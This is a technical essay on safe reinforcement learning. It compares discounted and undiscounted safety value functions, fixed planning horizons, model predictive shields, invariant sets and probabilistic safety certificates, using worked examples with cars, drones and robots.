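At γ = 0.99, a failure 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004. If the failure has a depth of 1, the doomed state has a value of −0.00004 and a safe state has a value of 0. A neural network therefore has to be accurate to the fifth decimal place to tell them apart.

Errors also build up from one update to the next. If every update comes out ε too low, the value of a safe state settles at −ε/(1−γ). It then equals the value of a state N steps before a failure of depth 1 when ε = (1−γ)γᴺ. For N = 1,000:

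| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of the doomed state | Error per update that hides the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | −0.37 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | −0.90 | 0.00009 |

The tolerable error is largest, at about 0.37/N, when γ = N/(N+1). The best effective horizon is therefore N+1 steps, almost exactly the time to failure. For the drone, that is a horizon of 12,001 steps and an error of at most 0.00003 per update. The sign-preserving value removes the bias, but it needs similar precision to the 2019 equation and nearly as long a horizon. Penalizing every step after the failure, as in the summed version, doesn't help either. It makes the values up to 1/(1−γ) times larger, but the network has to represent that larger range with the same absolute accuracy.

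A contraction also doesn't guarantee that the computed values ever reach the sign of their limit. In the earlier two-state loop, where the agent never fails, suppose both values start at −3 and γ = 0.9. After k rounds they are −3 × 0.9ᵏ, which approaches zero but is negative in every round. A designer who uses the sign-preserving value therefore has to accept slightly negative values as safe.

Even with such a tolerance, the gain over the 2019 equation can be large. Suppose the total error stays below 0.001 and the designer accepts every state with a learned value of at least −0.001. At γ = 0.99, this rule accepts all safe states and reliably rejects doomed ones up to 618 steps before a failure of depth 1. The exact solution of the 2019 equation rejects doomed states only up to 68 steps before such a failure when the margin beforehand is also 1. Whether a network can achieve an error this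 small depends on the problem.

### Reaching a target with the sign intact

For reach-avoid problems, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, discount both margins before comparing them. Without the disturbances that they also allow for, their value is

V(s) = max over policies and over τ ≥ 0 of min { γ^τ ℓ(s_τ), min over t ≤ τ of γᵗ g(s_t) }

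and the update is

V(s) = min { g(s), max { ℓ(s), γ max over actions of V(s') } }

The value is positive exactly when the agent can reach the target safely. For the earlier car, which must slow from 20 metres per second to 1 within 30 metres, the value at γ = 0.99 is +0.78, whereas the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues gave −1.40.

This requires the target and the set of permitted states to be open, meaning only strictly positive margins count. The earlier target margin −v therefore fails here too, because a car that can stop safely gets a value of zero, the same as a car that can only circle safely forever.

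Li and colleagues (2024) argue that their method makes discount annealing unnecessary because the set is correct at every γ. They write that if annealing solves N equations in turn, their method needs 1/N of the time in theory. This assumes that one equation at a fixed γ is as easy to learn accurately as each stage of annealing. But at γ = 0.99, a target 1,000 steps away with a margin of 1 has a value of only 0.00004, and raising γ to increase that value slows convergence again.

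They also prove that the value is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that its slope has an upper limit, if γ is below 1/L_f. The constant L_f bounds how much further apart two nearby states can get in one step. A limited slope makes the function easier for a neural network to fit, whereas the undiscounted reach-avoid value can jump. Their example is the system

x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d)

with a control u between −1 and 1 and a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is x below −1, and the system must keep x above −2. Starting between −2 and 0.5, the control can always succeed. From 0.5 upwards, the worst disturbance can prevent it, and the undiscounted value jumps there. The slope limit requires γ below 0.9901, an effective horizon of about 101 steps.

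In this system, the short horizon does little harm. From x = 0.49, the control needs about 500 steps to reach the target, and at γ = 0.99 the value is about 0.0024. Near the boundary, the value is roughly a quarter of the distance to it, so an error of 0.001 in the value moves the boundary by only about 0.004. Instability helps here, as it does with annealing, because few starting states take very long to reach the target.

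Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, prove the corresponding result in continuous time: the set is the same for every positive discount rate. Their limit on the value's slope holds only when the discount rate exceeds L_f, which here is the limit on how fast the system's velocity varies from state to state. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* shows that its own value is continuous even at lower rates, but no single limit on its slope applies there.

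A reach-avoid problem ends when the agent reaches its target, so Li and colleagues (2025) add a second function for agents that must stay safe afterward. It measures the agent's largest weighted distance from a small region inside the target, with weights that grow exponentially over time. This value is finite only if the distance shrinks at least as fast as the weights grow, so a finite value certifies that the agent can approach the region and remain near it. Growing weights are useful here because they emphasize the distant future, which is also why they spoil the contraction.

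*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a target where the agent can stay safe forever. The designer supplies this target, a small *base set*, and a controller that provably keeps the system inside it. The value of a policy from a given state is βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely after N steps, and 0 if it never does, where β is a discount factor. At β = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61 and arriving after 200 scores 0.13, so the best policy arrives safely and as soon as possible. Training maximizes the average value over starting states, and a start 1,000 steps away can score at most about 0.00004, so the network has little incentive to learn the long routes.

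That weakness reduces performance but not safety, because Yun and colleagues never use the learned value to certify a state. While the agent acts, the controller simulates the learned backup policy up to a fixed time ahead and permits only actions that preserve a safe return to the base set. A poor backup policy shrinks the region where the agent may operate. The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model of the system and a starting state from which the backup policy works. The controller must also solve an optimization problem at every decision, with at least one constraint for each simulated time point. At ten points a second, a drone whose landing site is 20 minutes away would need more than 12,000 constraints.

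Li and colleagues (2024) also check their results after training, because a network's output can have the wrong sign even where the exact solution has the correct one. They use either a bound on how fast trajectories diverge or a convex optimization to certify that every state in some neighbourhood reaches the target under any permitted disturbance.

### Looking further ahead in recorded runs

The λ-Reachability method of Chen and colleagues uses several recorded steps in each update. It learns the safety value of a given policy, so finding the best policy requires a further step. For each state in a recording, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n, takes the smallest margin over those steps, and sometimes includes the current estimate for the state where they end:

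V(s_t) = E [ min { g(s_t), …, g(s_{t+n−1}), b } ]

The number n equals k with probability (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so it averages 1/(1−λ). The last term b is the current estimate V(s_{t+n}) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise it is an upper bound on the margin, which has no effect on the minimum.

Two estimates can lead to different results only when the update uses b as an estimate, so the contraction factor is the average of δⁿ, which is δ(1−λ)/(1−δλ). For λ = δ = 0.99 this is 0.50, and seven rounds cut an error to less than 1% of its initial size. A one-step update at γ = 0.99 needs 459 rounds.

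With λ = 0, n is always 1, and the equation becomes

V(s) = (1−δ) g(s) + δ min { g(s), V(s') }

This is the 2019 equation for a fixed policy, with γ = δ. Chen and colleagues describe this case as the one-step update with γ = 1, but that is true only if δ = 1. Their main comparison uses δ = 0.99, so the λ = 0 version has the same bias as the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99.

At the other end, they prove that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1, for any δ below 1. They conclude that δ provides the stability and λ the accuracy, so that a designer no longer has to trade one for the other. The earlier example, with a margin of 1 for N steps and −m afterwards, shows how far this holds. Solving the equation for it gives

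V = 1 − (1+m) × [ (1−δ) λᴺ⁺¹ − (1−λ) δᴺ⁺¹ ] / (λ−δ)

for λ different from δ. Swapping λ and δ leaves the formula unchanged, so at a fixed λ below 1 both affect the accuracy. The table gives the smallest N at which the doomed state looks safe when m = 1.

| λ | δ | Average steps per update | Contraction factor | Doomed state looks safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 69 steps |
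| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.91 | 79 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.08 | 79 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 167 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 798 steps |

Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 improves both the contraction and the accuracy, which raising γ in the 2019 equation cannot do. It also requires more data, because the average update then needs 1,000 consecutive recorded steps. For the drone, with δ = 0.99, λ would have to be so close to 1 that about half of the draws from a full battery extend to the crash. Someone would have to record or simulate 20-minute flights that end in a crash.

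Recordings are finite, so Chen and colleagues draw the look-ahead length n only from lengths that fit in the rest of the recording. Near the end of a recording, the look-ahead is therefore short whatever λ is. They acknowledge that this biases the learned value, but they have not quantified the bias. They suggest matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure. A longer look-ahead also relies on the future being predictable, and the highest λ did not always work best on a real humanoid robot with noisy sensors.

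### Safe or unsafe, with no discount

If only the boundary of the safe set matters, the value can be a label. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, label each pair of a state and an action as safe or unsafe. With 1 for safe, their equation is

B(s, a) = 0 if s is a failure, and otherwise max over next actions of B(s', a')

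The equation has no discount, so a failure 12,000 steps away produces the same label as one on the next step. It has false solutions, but their theorem shows that every solution, except the one that labels everything unsafe, marks out a set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing. From any state labeled safe, some action leads to another state labeled safe, and an agent that keeps choosing such actions never fails. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and finitely many actions.

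It also implies that the agent cannot enter the marked set from outside. If one step from a permitted state led into the set, the equation would label that state safe too. Castellano and colleagues call the sets maximal in this sense, but a set can still omit safe states. Suppose the car has no reverse gear. One solution labels as unsafe every state from which the car would stop within a metre of the wall. These cars can only stay where they are or move closer, so their labels are consistent with each other, although a car parked half a metre from the wall is safe. With a reverse gear, the car could back away into the marked set, so this false labelling would no longer solve the equation.

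The remedy is for the designer to supply some states that are known to be safe. Any exact solution that respects them also labels as safe every state from which the agent can reach one of them without failing. For the car without a reverse gear, the supplied states have to include those in which the car is parked right up against the wall. For the drone, they could be the states in which it has landed.

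The algorithm trains a network on these states and then lets the agent act at random among the actions that the network labels safe. It uses the equation to compute new labels from the recorded transitions, adds the unsafe ones to the training data, and retrains until the network reproduces all the labels. Because retraining changes the network, the algorithm then recomputes the labels and repeats the process until the labels agree. Rounding each label to 0 or 1 removes small errors before they can accumulate. But a label still moves back only one step per round, and the agent finds failures by experiencing them, so early training should take place in a simulator.

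Castellano and colleagues criticize discounted methods because an approximately safe set may not be safe, since a small error at its boundary can let the agent leave the set permanently. The same criticism applies to their own network, which satisfies the equation only on the recorded transitions, while the theorem requires the equation to hold in every state.

### Growing the horizon backwards

The remaining route keeps the numerical margin and drops the discount by adding time to the value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* defines V(s, k) as the worst margin from step k to a final step K, under the best control and the worst disturbance. At step K, the value is simply the margin. Each earlier value then follows from the next one:

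V(s, k) = min { g(s), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(s', k+1) }

Because the final values are known, there are no false solutions to exclude. Training starts at step K and extends the horizon backwards one step at a time. The method divides the steps into windows, each with its own networks. After finishing a window, it freezes that window's networks and uses their values as the final values for the preceding window.

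Any error in a frozen window passes to all earlier windows, and without a discount it does not fade. If every step adds an error of ε in the same direction, the total after K steps is Kε, or 12,000ε for the drone. To limit this, the method simulates the learned policies from sampled states to the end of each window before freezing it. It then corrects the network using the simulated margins, giving extra weight to states the network misclassifies as safe. The simulated part of each target has no approximation error in the value, so errors enter mainly where one window meets the next.

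However, the simulation can only test the learned policies. A poor control policy makes the result too pessimistic, while a poor disturbance policy misses the worst case and makes it too optimistic. The method also needs a simulator in which controls and disturbances each affect the next state linearly. Its computation grows with the horizon, because each extension trains the policies and the value nearly to convergence before the next one starts. The drone would need 12,000 extensions, and the resulting values would still cover only the 20 minutes up to step K.

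## What is lost when the future is cut off at a fixed horizon?

A planner that looks only H steps ahead ignores any later failure, so it accepts states from which failure is inevitable, as long as the agent can avoid failing for H steps.

### How far ahead a car must look

At 20 metres per second the car needs 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, to stop. In the first T seconds of full braking it covers 20T − 4T² metres. A planner that looks T seconds ahead therefore accepts any distance to the wall that is at least that long, even if the car cannot stop in time. The last column gives the speed at which the car hits the wall if it starts braking only at the shortest accepted distance.

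| Look-ahead | Shortest accepted distance | Doomed distances accepted | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9 m | 9 to 25 m | 16 m/s |
| 10 steps | 16 m | 16 to 25 m | 12 m/s |
| 15 steps | 21 m | 21 to 25 m | 8 m/s |
| 20 steps | 24 m | 24 to 25 m | 4 m/s |
| 25 steps | 25 m | none | no impact |

Replanning at every step does not help. With a look-ahead of 15 steps, the car can keep driving at full speed until it is 21 metres from the wall, because up to that point there is always a plan that avoids a collision within those 15 steps. To stop in time, it needed to start braking four metres earlier. Althoff, who works on vehicle motion planning at the Technical University of Munich, warns that collisions may be unavoidable directly after the planning horizon.

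How many steps ahead the agent must look depends on its speed. For the car, 25 steps are enough at 20 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, a 25-step look-ahead treats doomed states between 50 and 56 metres from the wall as safe, and the car can hit the wall at 10 metres per second. The drone needs 12,000 steps. Li and colleagues (2022) formulate their problem without a time limit partly because a sufficient horizon is hard to predict for complex or uncertain systems.

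When a designer knows the longest possible time to failure, a fixed horizon can work better than discounting. A 25-step horizon classifies the car correctly at any speed up to 20 metres per second. A discount factor of 0.99, with an effective horizon of 100 steps, still makes the car brake two metres too late.

### A fixed ending and a random one

With states labelled safe or unsafe, as in the work of Li and colleagues (2026), a discount acts as a random ending, so a failure at step N has a weight of γᴺ. Here is the weight of a failure under both kinds of ending:

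| Step of the failure | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of 100 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random ending, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.007 |

A random ending gives even near failures too little weight, but it still gives the agent some reason to prevent distant ones. With a fixed horizon of 100 steps, an agent that can postpone a failure to step 101 gains nothing more by preventing it.

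With the random ending, the expected number of remaining steps is the same however long the run has lasted, so the best action depends only on the state. With a fixed end time, the best action also depends on the time left, which is why Hopper threw itself forward in its final steps.

### When training treats a time-out as an ending

Learning algorithms often confuse a simulator's time limit with the end of the task. Pardo and colleagues write the correct training target, after a step with reward r into state s', as

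- r, if the task really ended there
- r + γV(s') otherwise, including when the time ran out

The common mistake is to use the reward r alone as the target when an episode times out. If the only reward is a penalty for failing, a state at the time limit from which failure is inevitable gets a target of zero, the value of a perfectly safe state.

The same state can occur both in the middle of an episode and at its end, so the algorithm averages two conflicting targets, r + γV(s') when the episode continues and r when it stops. If the agent cannot observe the clock and meets the same states at every stage of its T-step episodes, the time limit has the same effect as a 1/T chance that the task ends at each step. The average target is then r + γ(1−1/T)V(s'), so the time limit acts as a second discount. With γ = 0.9999 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the combined factor is about 0.9989, and the effective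 horizon is 909 steps instead of 10,000. Raising γ further would barely lengthen the effective horizon, because it cannot exceed the episode length.

Pardo and colleagues tested the corrected target in a small grid world with two goals and three-step episodes. The corrected agent learned to head for the more valuable goal wherever it started, while the uncorrected agent headed for the nearer one.

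The correction fills in the missing future with an estimate that the algorithm must learn from experience. If every training flight of the drone starts with a full battery and lasts 1,000 steps, the algorithm has no data from flying on a nearly empty battery, so V(s') at the time-out contains no information about the crash. For this reason, Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely.

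### Plans that must end somewhere safe

In *model predictive control*, a controller plans N actions ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The standard way to prevent failures beyond the horizon is to require every plan to end in an *invariant set*, which here means a set of failure-free states in which a known controller can keep the system forever. For the car, it could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. The full safe set is the largest invariant set, but a smaller one is enough, so the designer can choose one that is easy to verify.

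With this requirement, a valid plan now implies a valid plan at every later step. *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) and *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025), which deals with quadrotors, both prove this by building the next plan out of the current one:

1. The current plan consists of N actions. They lead from the present state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to s_N. None of these states is a failure, and s_N lies in the invariant set.
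2. The agent carries out the first action. If the model is correct, it is now in s₁.
3. The remaining N−1 actions lead from s₁ to s_N through states that the controller has already checked.
4. In s_N, the known controller has an action that keeps the agent in the invariant set. Add this action to the end.
5. The result is a plan of N actions from s₁ that avoids failure and ends in the invariant set. The same argument then applies to the next step, and so on forever.

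The controller may search for a better plan, but it always has this one in reserve. If the car is 26 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, its plan could be to brake for 25 steps and stop one metre from the wall. One step later, the reserve plan is to brake for 24 steps and stand still for one.

A horizon that is too short now makes the controller too cautious instead of too bold. Braking for 15 steps slows the car by 12 metres per second, so above that speed no 15-step plan ends with the car at rest, however far away the wall is. A longer horizon lets the car drive faster, but the car is already safe with the short one.

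The drawback is that the designer must know an invariant set explicitly, as *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* (2023) points out. It is easy to choose a set that is not invariant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a hovering quadcopter as an example of a robot at a resting point. This is correct if the state consists of position and velocity, but hovering drains the battery, so once the state includes the battery level, only a landed quadcopter is at rest.

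A robot that stops among moving obstacles may still be hit, as a parked car can be. Fraichard and Bouraine consider it impossible in general to rule out every collision for a robot with a limited field of view in an unknown, changing environment. They guarantee only that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens.

### From "never" to "until"

Safe steps alone can't prove that an agent will never fail, however many there are, but a finite trajectory can if it safely reaches an invariant set where a known controller keeps the agent safe from then on. This turns the endless safety problem into a reach-avoid problem with the invariant set as its target. Li and colleagues (2023) split the largest invariant set into a target and the states that can reach it safely. They assume that the designer supplies the target and its controller, for instance by approximating the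 system as linear near a resting point, and they learn a policy for the remaining states.

This also reverses the error that discounting causes, because the exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation can only be too cautious. The drone might then turn down a flight because the landing site is too many steps away, which is a serious mistake but doesn't cause a crash.

The reformulation gives up some safe states. For example, a satellite may be able to hold its present orbit forever but be unable to reach a chosen parking orbit. If the target contains only the parking orbit, the satellite's present state counts as a failure to arrive. The designer can add the present orbit to the target, but only if they anticipate this case.

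### Simulating the fallback before acting

A *shield* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Bastani's version, *model predictive shielding*, does not search for a plan. It relies on a fixed backup policy, which for a car can simply be to slam on the brakes. At each step, the shield simulates the proposed action and then up to N steps of the backup policy:

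- If the simulation enters the invariant set without a failure, the agent carries out the proposed action.
- If the simulation fails, or has not reached the invariant set after N steps, the agent carries out the backup policy's action instead.

A simulation that is undecided or runs out of computing time counts as unsafe, which makes the finite horizon harmless. By contrast, a planner that only looks for failures accepts a state if it has found none by step H.

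Bastani proves that if the dynamics are known and deterministic, an agent that starts in the invariant set stays safe forever. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to the backup policy, which never leaves the states from which it can recover. The learned policy takes over again as soon as its actions pass the check, so the agent does not have to come to a full stop.

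The backup policy can be a neural network, as in the method of Yun and colleagues, and a poor one reduces performance but not safety. In their quadrotor task, a hand-designed backup could recover from 60% of the relevant states, while a learned one could recover from 84%.

Hsu and colleagues use their learned reach-avoid policy as the backup and call it an "untrusted oracle". They simulate the policy from a state to see what happens, rather than relying on the state's learned value. The discount affected how the policy learned, but it isn't used in the simulation. If the simulator is accurate, the check rejects any action after which the backup policy would fail before reaching the target. For an endless task, the target must also be a place where the agent can stay safe.

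We can calculate how much the simulator's accuracy matters for the car. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, but the simulator assumes 8. From 25 metres away at 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops just in time, while the real one hits the wall at 7 metres per second. That is faster than the 5.8 metres per second at which it hits the wall with discounting at γ = 0.99. Step 2 of the proof fails because the real car does not end up in s₁.

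A designer can allow for this by simulating the worst case, which here means braking from 28.6 metres. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to learned models. The plan must end with the whole region of predicted states inside the invariant set and with uncertainty below a fixed limit.

### What shields can promise

Often nobody knows an invariant set that a shield for a complicated system could aim for. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses the game emulator to try out possible continuations for H steps. The shield blocks any action that has no safe continuation of that length. If no action has one, the shield returns control to the original policy, so the agent has no protection in the states where it is already in danger.

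In tests on 43 safety rules with a horizon of five steps (H = 5), the shield removed all violations of the rules that an agent can always obey by reacting within the last ten frames. But one of the agents broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield. In Bowling, for example, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. Looking that far ahead by brute force is infeasible, because with 18 possible actions there are up to 1.9 million continuations of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten.

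A learned model of the environment makes a longer look-ahead practical but introduces model errors. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample possible futures from such a model to estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps. They prove that, given enough samples, the estimate is within ε of the true value with high probability if the model's error at each step is at most ε/n. Keeping the same guarantee over a horizon ten times as long therefore requires a limit on the error per step that is ten times smaller.

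A robot on a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid illustrates the limits of a short look-ahead. A shield that looks only two squares ahead detects no danger on the belt. Adding a learned estimate of safety at the end of each simulation helps the shield account for what happens later, but makes the result depend on a learned value again. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the learned estimate itself covers only a finite number of steps, H.

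A shield with an invariant set and a backup policy can guarantee more, even if it has to learn the system's dynamics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe a shield that accepts an action at step t if the backup policy's probability of then failing to bring the agent back safely is at most ε_t. The total risk is at most the sum of the ε_t. To keep the total at or below 1% for an hour at ten steps a second, the shield can allow a risk of 1 in 3.6 million at each step.

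An endless run can't allow a constant risk at every step, because the total risk would grow without limit. The permitted risk has to shrink over time, and *RECREG* (2026) proves a guarantee under the same condition for a wider class of safety rules. For example, the schedule 0.01/((t+1)(t+2)) adds up to exactly 1%. After an hour, it allows a risk of 8 in a trillion per step. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, meeting that limit requires a safety margin of 6.7 standard deviations, compared with 5.0 for the one-hour guarantee. The schedule is therefore less restrictive than it looks, but it depends on the model being right about errors too rare for anyone to have observed.

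## Can an agent avoid failure forever, or learn to, in a random world?

An agent whose hazard rate never drops below some positive number p will eventually fail, however small p is. Its chance of surviving T steps is at most (1−p)ᵀ, which shrinks to zero as T grows. To survive a million steps with 99% probability, an agent needs a constant hazard rate of about 1 in 100 million.

| Hazard rate per step | Average time to failure at ten steps a second | Chance of surviving a million steps |
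|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 28 hours | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 116 days | 99% |

A million steps take only 28 hours at this pace. Over a year, even the agent in the last row has a 96% chance of failing.

To survive forever, an agent needs a hazard rate that shrinks fast enough over time. If the rate at step t is 1/(t+2), the chance of surviving T steps is 1/(T+1), so eventual failure is still certain. If the rate is 1/(t+2)², the chance of survival levels off at one half. In general, the agent has a positive probability of surviving forever exactly when its hazard rates are all below 1 and have a finite sum.

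### A discount adds a hazard of its own

Read as a chance of 1−γ that the task ends after each step, a discount combines with a real hazard rate of p into a total hazard of

1 − γ(1−p) = (1−γ) + γp

When γ = 0.99 and p is 1 in 100 million, the discount contributes about a million times as much as the real risk, so changes in the real risk barely affect the objective.

Suppose an agent earns a reward at every step until it fails. A careful policy earns 1 per step and has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing at each step. A careless policy earns 1.0001 per step and has a 1 in a million chance of failing. Without discounting, the careful policy earns about 100 million on average before it fails, and the careless one about 1 million. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the average totals are 99.9999 and 100.0001, so the careless policy scores higher even though its reward per step is only 0.01%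 larger and its risk of failure is 100 times greater.

Discounting can cause the same mistake when safety is the only goal. A robot on a roof, for example, might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at every step. It can climb down in one step, with a 5% chance of falling, and is then safe on the ground. If it stays up, it is certain to fall eventually, after 17 minutes on average at ten steps per second. If it climbs down, it has a 95% chance of never falling. But with safe states labelled 1 and failures 0, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 0.990 for staying and 0.951 for climbing down. Climbing down scores higher only when γ is above about 0.998. If the chance of falling at each step on the roof were 1 in 100 million, γ would have to be above 0.9999998.

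### Lasting safety needs a region without risk

The robot can stay safe only because the ground is riskless. In *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, Tkachev and Abate (2012) prove that, under mild conditions, a riskless region is necessary for any chance of staying safe forever. They study random processes without a controller, so their results apply to an agent once its policy is fixed. Suppose the permitted region is closed and bounded, and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the present one. Then either the region contains an *absorbing set*, which is a set of states that the process, once inside, never leaves with probability 1, or the chance of staying in the region forever is zero from every state.

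For each n, the proof uses the set of states from which the process is certain to stay in the region for n steps. These sets shrink as n grows. If none of them is empty, some states belong to all of them, and a process that starts among those states stays among them forever. Otherwise, the set is empty for some number of steps m. The chance of staying in the region for m steps is then at most some ρ below 1 wherever the process starts, so the chance of staying for km steps is at most ρᵏ. A robot that is safe most of the time but has to risk crossing a road every thousand steps will therefore fail eventually.

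The agent doesn't have to enter the riskless region, as long as it approaches it fast enough. In an example from Tkachev and Abate, an object has to keep its position x between −1 and 1. Here is a special case, in which each step multiplies x by σ and by a random draw ξ from the standard normal distribution:

x' = σξx

The only point with no risk is x = 0, and an object that starts elsewhere never reaches it exactly. But with σ = 1, the distance to zero roughly halves in a typical step, and the risk falls much faster. The chance of leaving on the next step is 4.6% from x = 0.5 but only about 10⁻²³ from x = 0.1. The object therefore has a positive chance of staying inside forever. With σ = 2, it tends to drift outwards, and it eventually leaves with certainty from any starting point except zero. The switch between these two behaviours occurs at σ ≈ 1.89, where the average of log |σξ| is zero.

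If the noise had a constant size instead of shrinking with x, the object would eventually leave any bounded region. A controller could delay this but not prevent it, because a normally distributed disturbance occasionally exceeds any given limit.

Lasting safety is also sensitive to small errors in the model. Tkachev and Abate take a process that is certain to stay in the permitted region from some states, and add a jump that happens with probability δ at every step and may land outside. For any positive δ, the probability of lasting safety falls from 1 to 0. A model that predicts the next step almost perfectly can therefore be completely wrong about whether the process stays safe forever. They add that when a model comes only from measurements, a negligible change to it can remove every absorbing set. For example, a parked car is riskless in a model with no other traffic, but if another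 vehicle has any constant positive chance of hitting it at each step, its probability of lasting safety is zero.

### Computing the probability without a discount

If the policy is fixed, the probability of never failing from a safe state equals the average of that probability over the possible next states. A probability of zero everywhere also satisfies this equation. According to Tkachev and Abate, the true probability is the largest solution that does not exceed 1, and the solution is unique only when the true probability is zero everywhere. Similar false solutions in the non-random case led Akametalu and colleagues to introduce a discount.

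Using an average reward avoids both the discount and the false solutions. If the agent receives 1 at every step before a failure and 0 afterwards, the expected long-run average is the probability of never failing. This reward is the reverse of the earlier penalty, which applied at every step after a failure. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* that the best achievable average from a state is at least α exactly when some policy stays safe forever with probability at least α.

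They find this average with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of the values g(s) under two constraints for every state and action:

- g(s) is at least the average of g(s') over the possible next states.
- g(s) + h(s) is at least the present reward plus the average of h(s').

The extra function h tracks temporary differences between states. Adding up the second constraint around a loop of riskless states cancels the h terms, so the average of g around the loop must be at least 1, which rules out the false solution of zero. In the example of the robot on the roof, the program gives 1 on the ground and 0.95 on the roof, whatever the roof's hazard rate. The method requires finitely many states and known transition probabilities, so it can be used to plan with a model but not to learn one.

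### Certificates that bound the risk

For systems with continuous states, the exact probability of avoiding failure is often too hard to compute, but a lower bound may be enough. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues obtain one from a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. An example is a gambler's money in a game that never favours the gambler. If the gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot borrow, the chance of ever holding 100 coins is at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

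Their certificate is a function V that plays the role of the gambler's money. To show that the agent reaches a target without failing with probability at least p, V has to meet four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1−p) in every failure state.
4. Outside the target, and as long as V is at most 1/(1−p), each step lowers V by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average.

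For p = 0.99, the agent can fail only if V rises from 1 to 100, which has a probability of at most 1%. The fourth condition also prevents the agent from wandering forever, because V cannot keep falling by ε without becoming negative. On average, the agent reaches the target or the level 1/(1−p) within 1/ε steps.

A certificate for staying safe forever has no target and sets ε to zero. In the example above with σ = 1, the function V(x) = 100x² works for any start between −0.1 and 0.1. It is at most 1 at the start and 100 at the edge of the permitted region, and its average does not change from one step to the next. The object therefore stays inside the region forever with probability at least 99%.

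A certificate consists of inequalities instead of an equation, so it needs neither a contraction nor a discount. Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the policy and another as V. The guarantee holds only if the inequalities are true in every relevant state, and checking them requires a model of the system and the distribution of the disturbances. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the agent is unsafe.

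The fixed decrease ε also gives some protection against errors in the model. Suppose the real system has an extra chance δ of failing at each step that the model leaves out. For p = 0.99, V can be capped at 100, so the extra risk raises the expected next value by at most 100δ. With ε = 0.001, the certificate still holds for any δ below 1 in 100,000. A certificate for endless safety has ε = 0 and so has no such margin, which fits the result that a constant extra hazard of any size makes failure certain. For lasting safety, the designer would therefore want a riskless target that the agent reaches soon.

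Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, want a certificate that an algorithm can learn from experience without a model, and they keep the discount to get one. A *reach-avoid probability certificate* is any function that never exceeds the probability of success. With the signs reversed and the labels scaled to 1, their main version solves

V(s) = min { g(s), max { ℓ(s), γ E[V(s')] } }

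where E is the average over the policy's actions and the next states. The safety label g is −1 in failure states and 1 elsewhere, and the target label ℓ is 1 in the target and negative elsewhere. A positive V is a lower bound on the probability of success. However, a run that reaches the target after T steps contributes only γᵀ. If success is certain but takes 500 steps, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.7%.

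Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing V by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. They acknowledge that the result is an estimate and no longer a certified bound. The correction also leaves out the runs that fail. When the robot climbs down from the roof, V is 0.99 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.89, because a fall counts as −1. Dividing by 0.99 gives 0.90, although the true probability is 0.95. A simpler version of their equation counts failures as 0 and would give exactly 0.95 after the correction. However, it gives the learning algorithm much less feedback before the agent reaches the target.

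### No fixed number of trials is enough

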